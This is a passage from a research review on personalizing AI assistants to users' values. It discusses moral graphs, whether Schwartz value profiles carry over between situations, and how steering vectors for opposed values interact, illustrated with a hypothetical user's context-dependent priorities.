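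This is much narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense. "Honesty", for example, becomes several values. One person watches for claims that go beyond the evidence, another for ways that a listener could misunderstand, and a third for the feeling that the words are her own. A questionnaire could give all three the same score, though they would want different things from an assistant.

Klingefjord and colleagues store each value on a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of criteria. A chatbot interviews the user and then writes the card. If the user begins with a slogan, the chatbot asks what she paid attention to when she faced such a choice, or what someone she admires would pay attention to. She can edit the card until it fits. In a trial with 500 Americans, 97% ended up with a card.

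The cards don't show which value comes first, so participants also compared them. They read short stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that context, because it clarifies what the old one was about or balances it with other concerns. When most participants agree, the system records a link from one card to the other, labelled with the context. These links form a moral graph.

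Each link belongs to a context, so a graph can rank A above B in one context and B above A in another without contradiction. To find the best card for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A card scores well if people consider it wiser than cards that were themselves judged wiser than others.

The trial covered three questions: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who won't do his homework, and the weapons carried at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. It produced 85 values and 100 links, with a single small cycle in the judgements. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly.

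Participants may have agreed partly because GPT-4 was instructed to make every change in the stories look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Participants also chose cards written for their own question about as often (38.2% of the time) as cards written for the other two questions (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues read this as a sign that cards carry over to new situations, but it could equally mean that the context mattered little. The cards on offer had also been pre-selected for similarity to each participant's own value, which would also even out the rates.

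The moral graph was designed to guide one model for everybody, but a system could also build a graph from one person's cards and judgements. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate personalized models where a shared graph contains cycles. Hanne's card for legal matters might list what a rule is meant to protect and who would be harmed if she were wrong. Those criteria would help with a deduction that is unusual but clearly allowed, where "values rule-following" gives little guidance. However, the graph records only the order of values, not how much more one counts than another.

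### More contexts, less evidence for each

All these representations need more information from each user than a single profile does. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the moral graph trial. If a user's 15 choices are spread evenly over five areas of life, each area gets three, and the typical error of each estimate is a little over twice as large as it would be with all 15. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with PAL, where extra prototypes could make predictions worse if each user had supplied too few comparisons.

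A standard remedy in statistics is to start every area from the user's general profile and depart from it only as evidence accumulates. The system could move each weight a fraction $n/(n+10)$ of the way from its general value to the value observed in that area, where $n is the number of choices the user has made there. The weight would move 23% of the way after three choices and 75% after thirty. The 10 is arbitrary, but a developer could tune it on other users' data.

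This caution is necessary because dividing answers by context can make random choices look like a pattern. If a user answers three two-way questions in each of five areas by tossing a coin, a system that stores the majority answer for each area will reproduce 75% of those answers on average but predict only half of new ones. In 94% of such cases, the user will seem to lean one way in some areas and the other way in the rest. Random answers can therefore look very much like Hanne's reversal, so a system should treat a reversal as real only if it predicts choices the system hasn't yet seen.

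Even a reversal that predicts well may not be a value. A salesman may be truthful with friends but regularly mislead customers. A system could record that honesty applies among friends, mistaking a lapse for a principle. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts between people's values are illusory because the values apply in different contexts. This is plausible for two people who live differently, but within one person the same argument would excuse almost any inconsistency. The system can ask the person whether they endorse the difference. Hanne would, but the salesman might not.

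More complex mixtures are also harder for users to check. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether people could recognize an unlabeled version of their own Twitter feed that had been re-ranked by their values. They could, but less reliably as the combinations of values became more complex.

### Disagreement over which values are at stake

A context-dependent system also has to judge which values a text involves, and people disagree about that. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. After training and a test, each participant rated 30 posts. Everyone who read a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they were split on whether it expressed humility.

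On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of only 0.20. Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change to one rating can shift a value past many others. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other seventeen. The figure is more useful for comparing methods than as a verdict on how much people agree:

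| Compared with one person's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| One other person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.29 |
| The fine-tuned model adjusted to that person | 0.33 |

The adjusted model used each person's answers to 25 extra questions, chosen because they had divided people most in a pilot study. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.33 is modest, but it shows that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences in how people read.

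Part of that difference comes from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of self-direction, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If the same is true of questions to a chatbot, the shared relevance scores in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's pipeline are wrong in a predictable direction. A user who prizes independence would see it at stake in more questions than the scores indicate. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recognize that one scenario may raise different values for different people and suggest tailoring relevance to the user.

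Agreement may well be higher on what a request for advice involves than on ratings of posts, because the user often names her competing concerns. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's own check, people's ratings of how strongly answers expressed particular values correlated at 0.48 with the automatic judge's ratings. That figure was calculated differently from the ones in the table, so it can't be compared directly with them.

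### Hanne in four contexts

Hanne's priorities fit into a table with a row of weights for each context:

| Context | Independence | Rules | Tradition | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Family holidays | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Other free time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A classifier estimates the probability $g_c(q)$ that question $q$ belongs to context $c$, and the system averages the rows accordingly:

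$$r(\text{answer}) = \sum_c g_c(q) \sum_v w_{c,v}\, s_v.$$

Here $w_{c,v}$ is the weight on value $v$ in context $c$, and $s_v$ is the answer's score on that value. The fixed formula failed on a pair of answers, a daring one with 8 for independence and 2 for rules and a cautious one with 3 and 9. With the weights in the career row, the daring answer scores higher, 6.2 to 4.8. With those in the law row, the cautious one does, 7.8 to 3.2. Tradition and novelty no longer conflict either, because each has the larger weight in a different part of her life.

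Averaging the weights can fail when contexts overlap. Suppose Hanne asks how to get out of a non-compete clause, and the classifier rates this as 80% a career question and 20% a legal one. The averaged weights are 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for rules, and the daring answer wins by 5.6 to 5.4. But Hanne wants the law to come first whenever it is involved at all, and an average can't express that priority. The system would need a rule that any question with a noticeable legal element uses the law row alone.

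Her preferred bluntness of 6 can stay outside the table as an ideal point, since it doesn't vary between these contexts. The ban on revealing friends' secrets also has to stay outside the table. If she asks how to win over a new client who knows her friend, the classifier will probably choose the career row, which contains nothing to protect the friend's secrets.

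## Does a person's value profile carry over between situations?

Collecting four rows of weights from Hanne is worthwhile only if a single row would predict her poorly. The case for a single row rests on Schwartz's claim that values are trans-situational, meaning the same goals matter to a person at work, at school, among friends and among strangers.

The claim doesn't imply that a person's top value prevails in every conflict, because a value has to be relevant to the situation before it influences action. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), including Schwartz, reconcile these ideas by distinguishing value traits from value states. A value trait is how important a goal is to someone in general, and a value state is how important it is to her during a particular act. Someone with a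 strong benevolence trait notices and responds to occasions for benevolence more readily than other people do, even though she doesn't behave benevolently all day.

This leaves open how closely a person's states follow her traits. If they follow loosely, an accurate profile can still be of little help in answering the question she has just asked.

### Rankings that change with the issue

In 1996 the psychologists Seligman and Katz argued that people construct a ranking of values to suit each issue, rather than having a single ranking. *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues* (Heath, 2004) describes their example of a person who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. She ranks the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take a life, but below a woman's freedom to choose.

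A fixed ranking can produce the same two positions if the two freedoms count as different values. Someone who always puts a woman's control over her body first, life second and the powers of the state third will hold both positions. The example is therefore stronger evidence against lists with a single entry for "freedom" than against stable priorities.

There is some direct evidence that the setting matters. *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas* (Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist, 1994) found that values related differently to environmental dilemmas when rated as guiding principles in life than when rated as guiding principles for the environment. Heath surveyed 225 and then 284 residents of Victoria, Canada, about conflicts between protecting the environment and economic gain. Participants rated the importance of both values in several versions of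 the same situation. Their ratings depended most on how soon the environmental damage would occur, then on whether their own interests were at stake. Social norms affected public decisions but not private ones.

The more strongly someone endorsed a value in general, the less the situation changed their rating of it, and people who endorsed neither value strongly changed most. The shifts may be exaggerated, because participants judged the versions one after another and could easily see what differed. Still, the pattern suggests that a profile carries over best for people with clear priorities. Many people would not fit that description, since the largest class in Magun and colleagues' European typology had only weak preferences.

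Research on political opinion gives more support to a single profile. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* (Goren, Schoen and colleagues) argues that self-transcendence and conservation values guide opinions in all major policy areas. Earlier research had found separate political values for welfare, culture and foreign affairs. But an opinion on welfare policy covers many cases, so it may follow general values more closely than a decision about one case would.

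### Values during a single activity

The most detailed evidence on value states comes from 374 Polish participants, mostly women, with an average age of 24. Seven times a day for a week, they answered a survey on their phones about what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity.

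*Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) analysed the resulting 13,873 activities. The ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle for activities participants had chosen, but not for those imposed on them. The values' order of importance during activities differed substantially from their order in the questionnaire, and Skimina and colleagues conclude that the order during activities depends more on the situation than on a person's general ranking. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) adds that the ratings varied more within each person than between people.

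Some activities went with particular values. The 2019 paper looked at cases in which a value was unusually important during a chosen activity. For watching television, the value was pleasure in 49% of these cases. For travelling by car, train or plane, it was personal safety in 44%, and for preparing for school, it was achievement in 43%. But most of the common activities had no single dominant value. People's reasons for exercising, for example, included competition, health and enjoyment.

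The questions probably account for part of the gap between the two rankings. To measure the value of controlling resources, participants rated on their phones how important it had been to "gain some advantage for yourself". They rated this highly for sleeping and eating, which have little to do with wealth. Ratings for helping strangers were highest for working, apparently because people took the question to be partly about doing what others expected.

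There is also a difference between typical rankings and differences among people. Suppose legal questions lower everyone's rating of independence by two points and raise everyone's rating of rules by one:

| | Independence | Rules | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanne in general | 5 | 4 | Independence |
| Jonas in general | 3 | 4 | Rules |
| Hanne on legal questions | 3 | 5 | Rules |
| Jonas on legal questions | 1 | 5 | Rules |

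Hanne's general ranking puts her values in the wrong order for legal questions, but she still scores two points higher than Jonas on independence, exactly as her profile predicts. A system could therefore store one profile for each user and one table of typical shifts for everyone. It would need separate rows for Hanne only where her priorities shift differently from other people's.

### Values and the perception of situations

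People with different values might also experience different situations, either because they seek out different ones or because they interpret the same one differently. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, Kesberg and Keller (2018) asked 154 Americans and 84 German students to divide their last working day into episodes. Participants rated each of the 2,936 episodes on eight characteristics, including duty, conflict, deception and opportunities to socialize.

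People who valued power more reported more deception, with correlations of 0.26 in the American sample and 0.23 in the German one. They also reported more conflict and threat (0.25 and 0.30). Many other links appeared in only one sample. Americans who valued self-direction reported less conflict and threat (−0.33), but among Germans the correlation was only −0.07. People who valued conformity reported slightly more conflict in the American sample and slightly less in the German one. Kesberg and Keller acknowledge that no clear pattern emerged.

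The samples differed in age, occupation and questionnaire as well as country, so it is hard to say why the results diverged. The study also can't distinguish between people choosing different situations and people interpreting similar situations differently. An AI assistant should respond differently in each case, but a value profile doesn't show which one applies. If a user who values power works in a ruthless office, the assistant should believe her account of her colleagues. If she tends to see deception where others don't, accepting her account will reinforce the tendency.

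### Rankings for concrete questions

Re3Culture, the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, is the closest test of whether questionnaire results carry over to the kind of question people ask a chatbot. It contains the responses of over 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to more than 6,000 questions set in specific situations, on subjects such as family, work and law.

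Participants first completed the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they chose the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing and ranked them. Finally, they wrote an answer guided by that ranking.

To compare the two measures, the researchers had a language model translate the chosen values into Schwartz's ten. When a participant had ranked two values differently for a question, her questionnaire put them in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering. Questionnaires from people whose profiles were less like hers matched her rankings less often, so the small margin over chance probably reflects some information about the individual.

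Priorities also changed with the topic. The figures below are average shares of the emphasis that participants placed on the ten values:

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices and direction | 0.115 | 0.361 |

This is very close to Hanne's reversal between law and career, which suggests that her reversal is fairly typical. But these are averages over groups, so they don't show that the same individuals reversed their priorities. They also don't show whether participants ranked the values differently for legal questions or whether those questions only made conformity relevant more often.

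The situated rankings carried information about what people wanted. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers fitted the values participants had chosen, and that 34.9% clearly followed the order of priority. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answer, the figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%. Some agreement is unsurprising, since participants had just ranked the values meant to guide their answers. But most answers were still compatible with the wrong order, so a profile that misorders two values won't always lead to bad advice.

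Choices between chatbot answers would be a poor substitute for these rankings. The researchers also examined conversations about values and controversial topics in PRISM, where users had explained their choice of answer. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Users didn't consistently mention values more often when the answers expressed more divergent values. They did so in 5.7% of explanations for the most similar quarter of answer pairs, 15.5% for the next quarter and 10.4% for the most different quarter.

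People may call an answer helpful because it agrees with them, so 11.4% probably underestimates how often values matter. Even so, the figure is a good reason not to treat success at predicting such choices as evidence that a value profile carries over between situations.

### How much the limits explain

Three percentage points above chance is a very small margin, and flaws in the measurements must be part of the reason. In Kesberg and Keller's American sample, which also answered the 21-item questionnaire, reliability ranged from 0.43 for tradition to 0.77 for stimulation.

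A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If two measures are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, they agree on which side of the average someone falls with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

If we treat the order of two values in the same way, an accuracy of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If the difference between two questionnaire scores has a reliability of only 0.5, removing all the measurement error from it would divide the correlation by the square root of 0.5, raising the correlation to 0.13 and the accuracy to 54%.

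The translation into ten values also introduces errors, because "respect for parents", for example, could count as tradition, conformity or benevolence. If the model had scrambled the order of half the pairs, an overall accuracy of 53% would mean 56% on the other half. Even with both corrections, the result would stay below 60%.

GPT-5.2 kept only the candidate questions on which values could change the answer, and participants then kept those on which they thought cultures differed. A profile might do better on ordinary questions, where one value is clearly more important. But a system needs a profile less for those questions, and real requests for advice often involve conflicts between values.

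The test also compared only values that a participant had already chosen as relevant, so it didn't measure whether people who prize tradition notice it in more questions, which a profile might predict well. Epstein and colleagues' work on social media posts suggests that this happens for some values. And because the test used each person's general ranking for every topic, it didn't count differences between people that remain when a topic shifts everyone's priorities in the same way. Adding the typical shift for each topic could raise the accuracy considerably.

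Given these limits, a profile could be more useful than 53% suggests, but the limits don't show that it is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's gains from steering don't show this either, because their measure was how well answers matched the questionnaire, rather than how well they matched users' choices in the situation.

### Averages and single choices

These findings may be compatible if a profile predicts someone's average priorities over many situations much better than her priorities in any one. The details of a single case can outweigh a general tendency, but the effects of many such details cancel out over a hundred cases.

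Personality research supports the idea that a person can vary a great deal from hour to hour and still have a very stable average. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites findings that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary personality states. Yet in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's weekly averages for experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next.

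The evidence on values is weaker. Skimina found stronger links between values and behaviour when people reported a year's activities than when they reported a week's. But the yearly reports relied on memory, which may favour behaviour that fits a person's self-image, and the two studies used different people and different lists of activities. Even over a year, only four of the nineteen values had a clear set of associated activities, and nine had none. The list included few activities at work or with other people, where values such as achievement and benevolence would be most visible.

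Averages can also hide what matters to a person in the moment. People who placed more value on tradition prayed more often, but people who placed more value on caring for those close to them did not. Yet participants valued caring more while they were praying, perhaps because they were praying for their families. A profile based on averages would correctly predict who prays more often but could miss what a particular prayer is about.

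It is possible to estimate how much averaging would help in Re3Culture. Let $s$ be the share of the variation in situated priorities that comes from lasting differences between people. If the rest varies independently from one situation to the next, then

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{r_{\text{single}}}{\sqrt{s}},$$

where $r_{\text{single}}$ is the profile's correlation with priorities in one situation and $r_{\text{average}}$ is its correlation with a person's long-run average. With the correlation of 0.09 implied by 53% accuracy, this gives:

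| Share of variation between people | Correlation with the long-run average | Pairs of values in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.16 | 55% |
| 18% | 0.22 | 57% |
| 5% | 0.42 | 64% |
| 2% | 0.67 | 73% |

The first two rows use the range found for personality, where averaging barely helps. The profile becomes a good guide to the average only if lasting differences make up a very small part of what people do on each occasion. That could be true of Re3Culture, because errors in translating the values add variation unrelated to the person. But the average would then be a poor guide to the next question.

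An assistant's accuracy about a person matters both on average and in each situation. A small tendency in the right direction may be worth having when the assistant chooses examples or suggests activities, since a mistake does little harm and the benefits add up over hundreds of answers. But when Hanne asks about a tax deduction, being right about her on average won't help if that one answer is wrong.

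### A test that would decide it

A decisive test would have to follow the same people across situations. Several hundred participants could complete the 57-item questionnaire, then rank the relevant values and choose an answer in 40 situations spread evenly over four areas of life. A month later, they would respond to 40 new situations. Collecting both rankings and choices would show whether people's priorities changed when their answers did. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being* addresses a similar question about character strengths, using daily diaries to test whether a general trait is the sum of its momentary expressions.

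The researchers would use the first month to fit four predictors of the second month's rankings and choices:

- the questionnaire profile alone;
- the typical priorities for each area, with no information about the individual;
- those typical priorities, adjusted by the individual's questionnaire profile;
- those typical priorities, adjusted by how the individual ranked values in the same area a month earlier.

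If the third predictor did about as well as the fourth, one profile per person would be enough, provided the system also accounted for how priorities usually shift. If the fourth did clearly better, people would have lasting priorities of their own in each area, and Hanne's four rows would be worth storing. But the fourth has an advantage because it uses data from the same kind of task it predicts, so a fair comparison would include a fifth predictor that adjusts the typical priorities by the person's average ranking over all 40 earlier situations.

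The researchers could use the same data to test the reconciliation, by correlating questionnaire scores with people's priorities in one situation, then with their average priorities over 5, 10 and 40 situations. If the correlation rose steeply, that would support using a profile for broad tendencies. If it stayed flat, that would mean the questionnaire measures something largely unrelated to what people want from advice. If even the second predictor matched the others, the system would do better to learn about the topic than about the user.

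## Can one value be raised without moving the others?

Even if a profile predicted Hanne well in every situation, a model would still have to act on it. The circle of values suggests that putting more emphasis on one value will change others too, whereas a panel of sliders, one for each value, assumes that each can be moved alone. If a model has learned from human writing which values go together, raising tradition should also raise its neighbours, such as conformity, and lower stimulation, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

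Many users might welcome linked sliders, since setting one saves them from setting the others. But Hanne wants both tradition and novelty to be high. If each point she adds to one takes half a point off the other, she can still gain a point on both by moving each slider up by two. If each point takes off a full point, she can't raise both, because any gain on one is an equal loss on the other.

### Looking for the circle inside a model

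Steering vectors allow a fairly direct test, because researchers can measure the angle between any two of them. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) assembled 26,428 examples for 20 values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity. Each example contains a question, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. They computed a vector for each value with seven methods, using 200 examples per value.

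Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18° \times k)$. This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows how well the measured similarities of all 190 pairs in Qwen3.5-9B followed this prediction, and how much more often the steered base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

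| How the method finds a vector | Rank correlation with the circle, base model | After instruction tuning | Steering gain, base model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares activations (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 | 9.4 to 11.7 |
| Optimizes the model's output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 5.5 to 9.6 |

The first kind of method starts from the activations that the two sorts of answer produce, so the vector reflects how the model represents the value. The second kind searches for any direction that makes the model pick the right answer, and that direction can work well even if it has little to do with how the model represents the value.

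A correlation of 0.51 is clear evidence of a circle, but a loose one, since it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Larger models matched the circle better. With one method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 in one with 9 billion. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, weakened the match. People mostly talk to tuned models, so their correlation of 0.33 is more relevant to personalization.

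Some of the agreement may come from the examples. Most are based on arguments that people had labelled with values, often several at once, so an argument for keeping a religious festival could contribute to the vectors for both tradition and conformity. When Abootorabi and colleagues used single-label examples wherever they could, the best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the correlation for unsteered activations fell from 0.22 to 0.12. They attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. The gap between the two kinds of method remained.

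In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from answers in which a model expressed the value unprompted and one from answers in which it was instructed to. They then extracted the direction the two vectors share. In Qwen2.5-7B, two components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions, compared with only 22% if the directions were all at right angles to one another. The values therefore differ mainly along two dimensions, the number needed to arrange them in a circle.

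The order of the values around that circle is much less certain. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit to Schwartz's arrangement, the four larger groups of values scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. The ten individual values scored 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions. In the other two models Han and colleagues tested this way, the ten values fit barely better than random directions. A model may therefore distinguish conservation from openness to change quite well but still place tradition and conformity almost arbitrarily within their group.

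### What happens to the other values

In a second test, Abootorabi and colleagues tested how steering changes a model's answers, which a user would notice but the angles between vectors don't show. They steered the model towards one value at a time and measured how often it then chose answers that expressed each of the other nineteen. Some vectors raise nearly every value and some values are easy to raise, so they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average increase from each result. They then checked whether the remaining effect shrank as the distance between the two values around the circle grew.

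With the methods that compare activations, values closer to the target generally gained more. The rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. With the output-optimized methods, it was only 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and was negative in Llama, where opposed values tended to gain more than neighbouring ones. Weaker steering may explain part of the negative correlation in Llama, since these methods improved the target value there by only 6 to 7.5 points, compared with more than 17 for three of the other four methods.

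The test suggests that sliders built from activations would move together. But the published scores subtract the average improvement, so they can't show whether raising tradition would lower Hanne's novelty or just raise it less than other values. Suppose raising tradition improves conformity by 12 points and stimulation by 4, when the average improvement is 8. Stimulation then scores −4, although it went up. The test also used only base models, where the circle is clearest.

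Prompting and fine-tuning have side effects too. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, had four models judge actions in everyday scenes before and after pushing them towards or away from a value. They then measured how closely changes in different values were correlated across scenes. Changes in conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, were among those most often correlated with changes in other values.

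Joint movement depended on more than how far the target moved. In one fine-tuning run meant to weaken power as a value in a small Qwen model, an intermediate version and the final one made similar gains toward that goal (0.120 and 0.109), but their joint movement scores were 0.126 and 0.158. A developer who measures all the values could therefore choose the version that disturbs the others less.

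These links were weak. With ten values, scores of 0.09 to 0.16 imply a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between the changes in two values (excluding each value's perfect correlation with itself). But a low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect. If novelty fell by the same amount in every scene, its change wouldn't correlate with anything, but Hanne would still get worse advice.

### Where models differ from people

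The circle might also misrepresent how a model's values relate to each other. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked 35 people and 12 models to rank the same 140 moral statements. All had to fill the same quotas, with only eight statements in the top category, so none could rate everything as important. The people's rankings reflected three main outlooks, centred on protecting others, civic decency, and liberty with accountability. Two statements counted as close if these outlooks ranked them similarly.

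The models' structure barely resembled the human one. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was never above 0.18, and for some models it was slightly negative. Agreement also varied within a single model across regions of the circle. Two models returned the same ranking every time, so Zheng and colleagues had no variation from which to calculate a structure.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the human distances come from differences between people, while each model's distances come from differences between repeated runs of the same model. A model could have thoroughly human priorities and still vary between runs for reasons unrelated to values. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by matching each model's average ranking with the most similar human outlook. It also found little agreement, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.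 But GPT-5.1's average rankings before and after the instructions were reworded correlated at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another. Models may simply be inconsistent at ranking 140 statements at once.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a partial match with Schwartz's values. It derives five values from language models and correlates them with the models' scores on Schwartz's values. One of the five, rationality, has no close counterpart in Schwartz's list. Another, risk-taking, correlates at about 0.6 with both stimulation and self-direction, at −0.57 with tradition and at −0.78 with security. The models' scores therefore show the opposition between openness and conservation, which is the part of Schwartz's circle that causes trouble for Hanne.

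Some values may also be harder to change than others, so moving two sliders by the same distance could have very different effects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that describing different social situations in the prompt easily changed how much models favoured power, stimulation and hedonism but hardly affected universalism and benevolence.

### A shortcut or a stereotype

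There is a good case for leaving the values linked. If the circle holds for most users, a model that follows it will suit them without asking them more questions, and a few numbers could replace nineteen sliders. The links also make the effects of a change more predictable. Abootorabi and colleagues regard the human-like pattern as an advantage because a vector that ignores the circle still has side effects, which nobody can predict.

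The case against is that a link between values can have several causes, and only some of them should affect Hanne's advice. Sometimes the situation puts two values in conflict, as when a family holiday and a climbing trip fall on the same weekend, and a good adviser has to take that into account. In other cases, two values seem opposed only because few people hold both, or because they seldom appear together in the examples used to build the vectors. If a model lowers her novelty value for either of these last two reasons, it is stereotyping her.

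A higher score in *Steering Geometry* also isn't necessarily better for personalization, because it measures agreement with the textbook circle rather than with people. The circle assigns opposed values a similarity of −1, but Steinmetz and colleagues found that people's ratings of them correlate only weakly. Centring makes these correlations more negative, though generally still far from −1. A model that matched the circle perfectly would therefore treat tradition and novelty as much more opposed than most people do.

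A sensible compromise would be to use the circle to estimate the sliders a user hasn't touched and leave the ones she has set unchanged. If Hanne raises only tradition, the system can guess that she cares less about novelty. If she then raises novelty too, it should drop that guess. This works only if the model can raise two opposed values together.

### Adding vectors for opposed values

The obvious way to raise two values is to add their steering vectors. Take two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $c$. The sum pushes the model along each of them by

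$$(v_1 + v_2)\cdot v_1 = 1 + c.$$

If $c$ is negative, each value gets less of a push than it would from its own vector. Multiplying the sum by $1/(1+c)$ restores the full push, but the combined vector then has a length of $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$:

| Cosine between the vectors | Push each value receives | Length needed for a full push on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
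| −1 | 0 | Impossible |

Steering with too long a vector makes a model's text incoherent, so the method can work when two values conflict moderately but not when they are almost exactly opposed.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the second row. It measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in a small Llama model. Many experts write concisely, so opposed vectors don't prove that an answer can't have both qualities.

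ORBIT, an alternative to adding vectors, rotates the model's activations within the space that all the chosen traits span. At each token (a word or part of a word), it checks which traits the activations oppose and corrects only for those. This seems well suited to Hanne, because a holiday plan can serve tradition in a sentence about dinner and novelty in the next one.

For pairs of personality traits in the same model, the average rating was 1.8 out of 10 without steering, 2.5 with added vectors and 4.0 with ORBIT. ORBIT's advantage was much smaller for pairs of tones, which averaged 5.1, 5.7 and 5.9 respectively. Ghasemi and colleagues did not test Schwartz's values, and Abootorabi and colleagues steered only one value at a time, so neither experiment shows what happens when a system raises tradition and novelty together.

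Vectors can also interfere with each other for reasons unrelated to opposition. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers compute each vector from an unsteered model, so a second vector applied at a later layer may not fit the activations once the first has changed them. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method of applying two vectors at once reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. A weak result from testing only tradition and novelty together would therefore not prove that their vectors had cancelled.

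A component shared by both vectors can also hide cancellation. If both were computed against neutral answers, both may contain a general component $m$ for talking about values. Let the tradition vector be $m + d$ and the novelty vector $m - d$. Their sum is $2m$, which makes the answer sound more concerned with values but favours neither tradition nor novelty. If $m$ is large, the angle between the original vectors might not show that they conflict. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average vector before measuring angles, so their results describe the $d$ parts.

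Han and colleagues found a different kind of shared component in the vectors from prompted answers. For all ten values, these vectors differed from the unprompted ones in a similar direction, which seems to make a model follow instructions more closely. Adding several prompted vectors would strengthen that tendency along with the values.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using questions that leave room for both values, such as how to spend a week off. It would compare tradition and stimulation with two control pairs, one of neighbouring values and one of values about a quarter of the circle apart. For each pair, the researchers would steer an instruction-tuned model with each value's vector alone, with the sum of the two vectors, and with a single vector computed from answers that serve both values. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) takes this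 last approach with personality and tests whether a direction extracted for two targets together is just a combination of the separate ones. The researchers would also compare steering with a plain written instruction to serve both values.

Raters would have to score the two values separately. If the summed vector fell short mainly for the opposed pair, and by about as much as the angle between the two vectors predicts, the cause would probably be cancellation. If the jointly computed vector then succeeded, that would show that the model can represent the combination and that adding the vectors caused the failure. If only the written instruction worked, a sentence in Hanne's profile would serve her better than two sliders.

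## Do preference data show stable differences between users?

A system that infers Hanne's profile from her past choices, instead of asking her for an instruction, can personalize only if those choices differ from other people's in lasting ways. Otherwise it learns only what everybody likes. Most experiments on learned embeddings used invented users, with differences the researchers had built in. Data from real people provide much weaker evidence of lasting differences.

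### Two datasets of real choices

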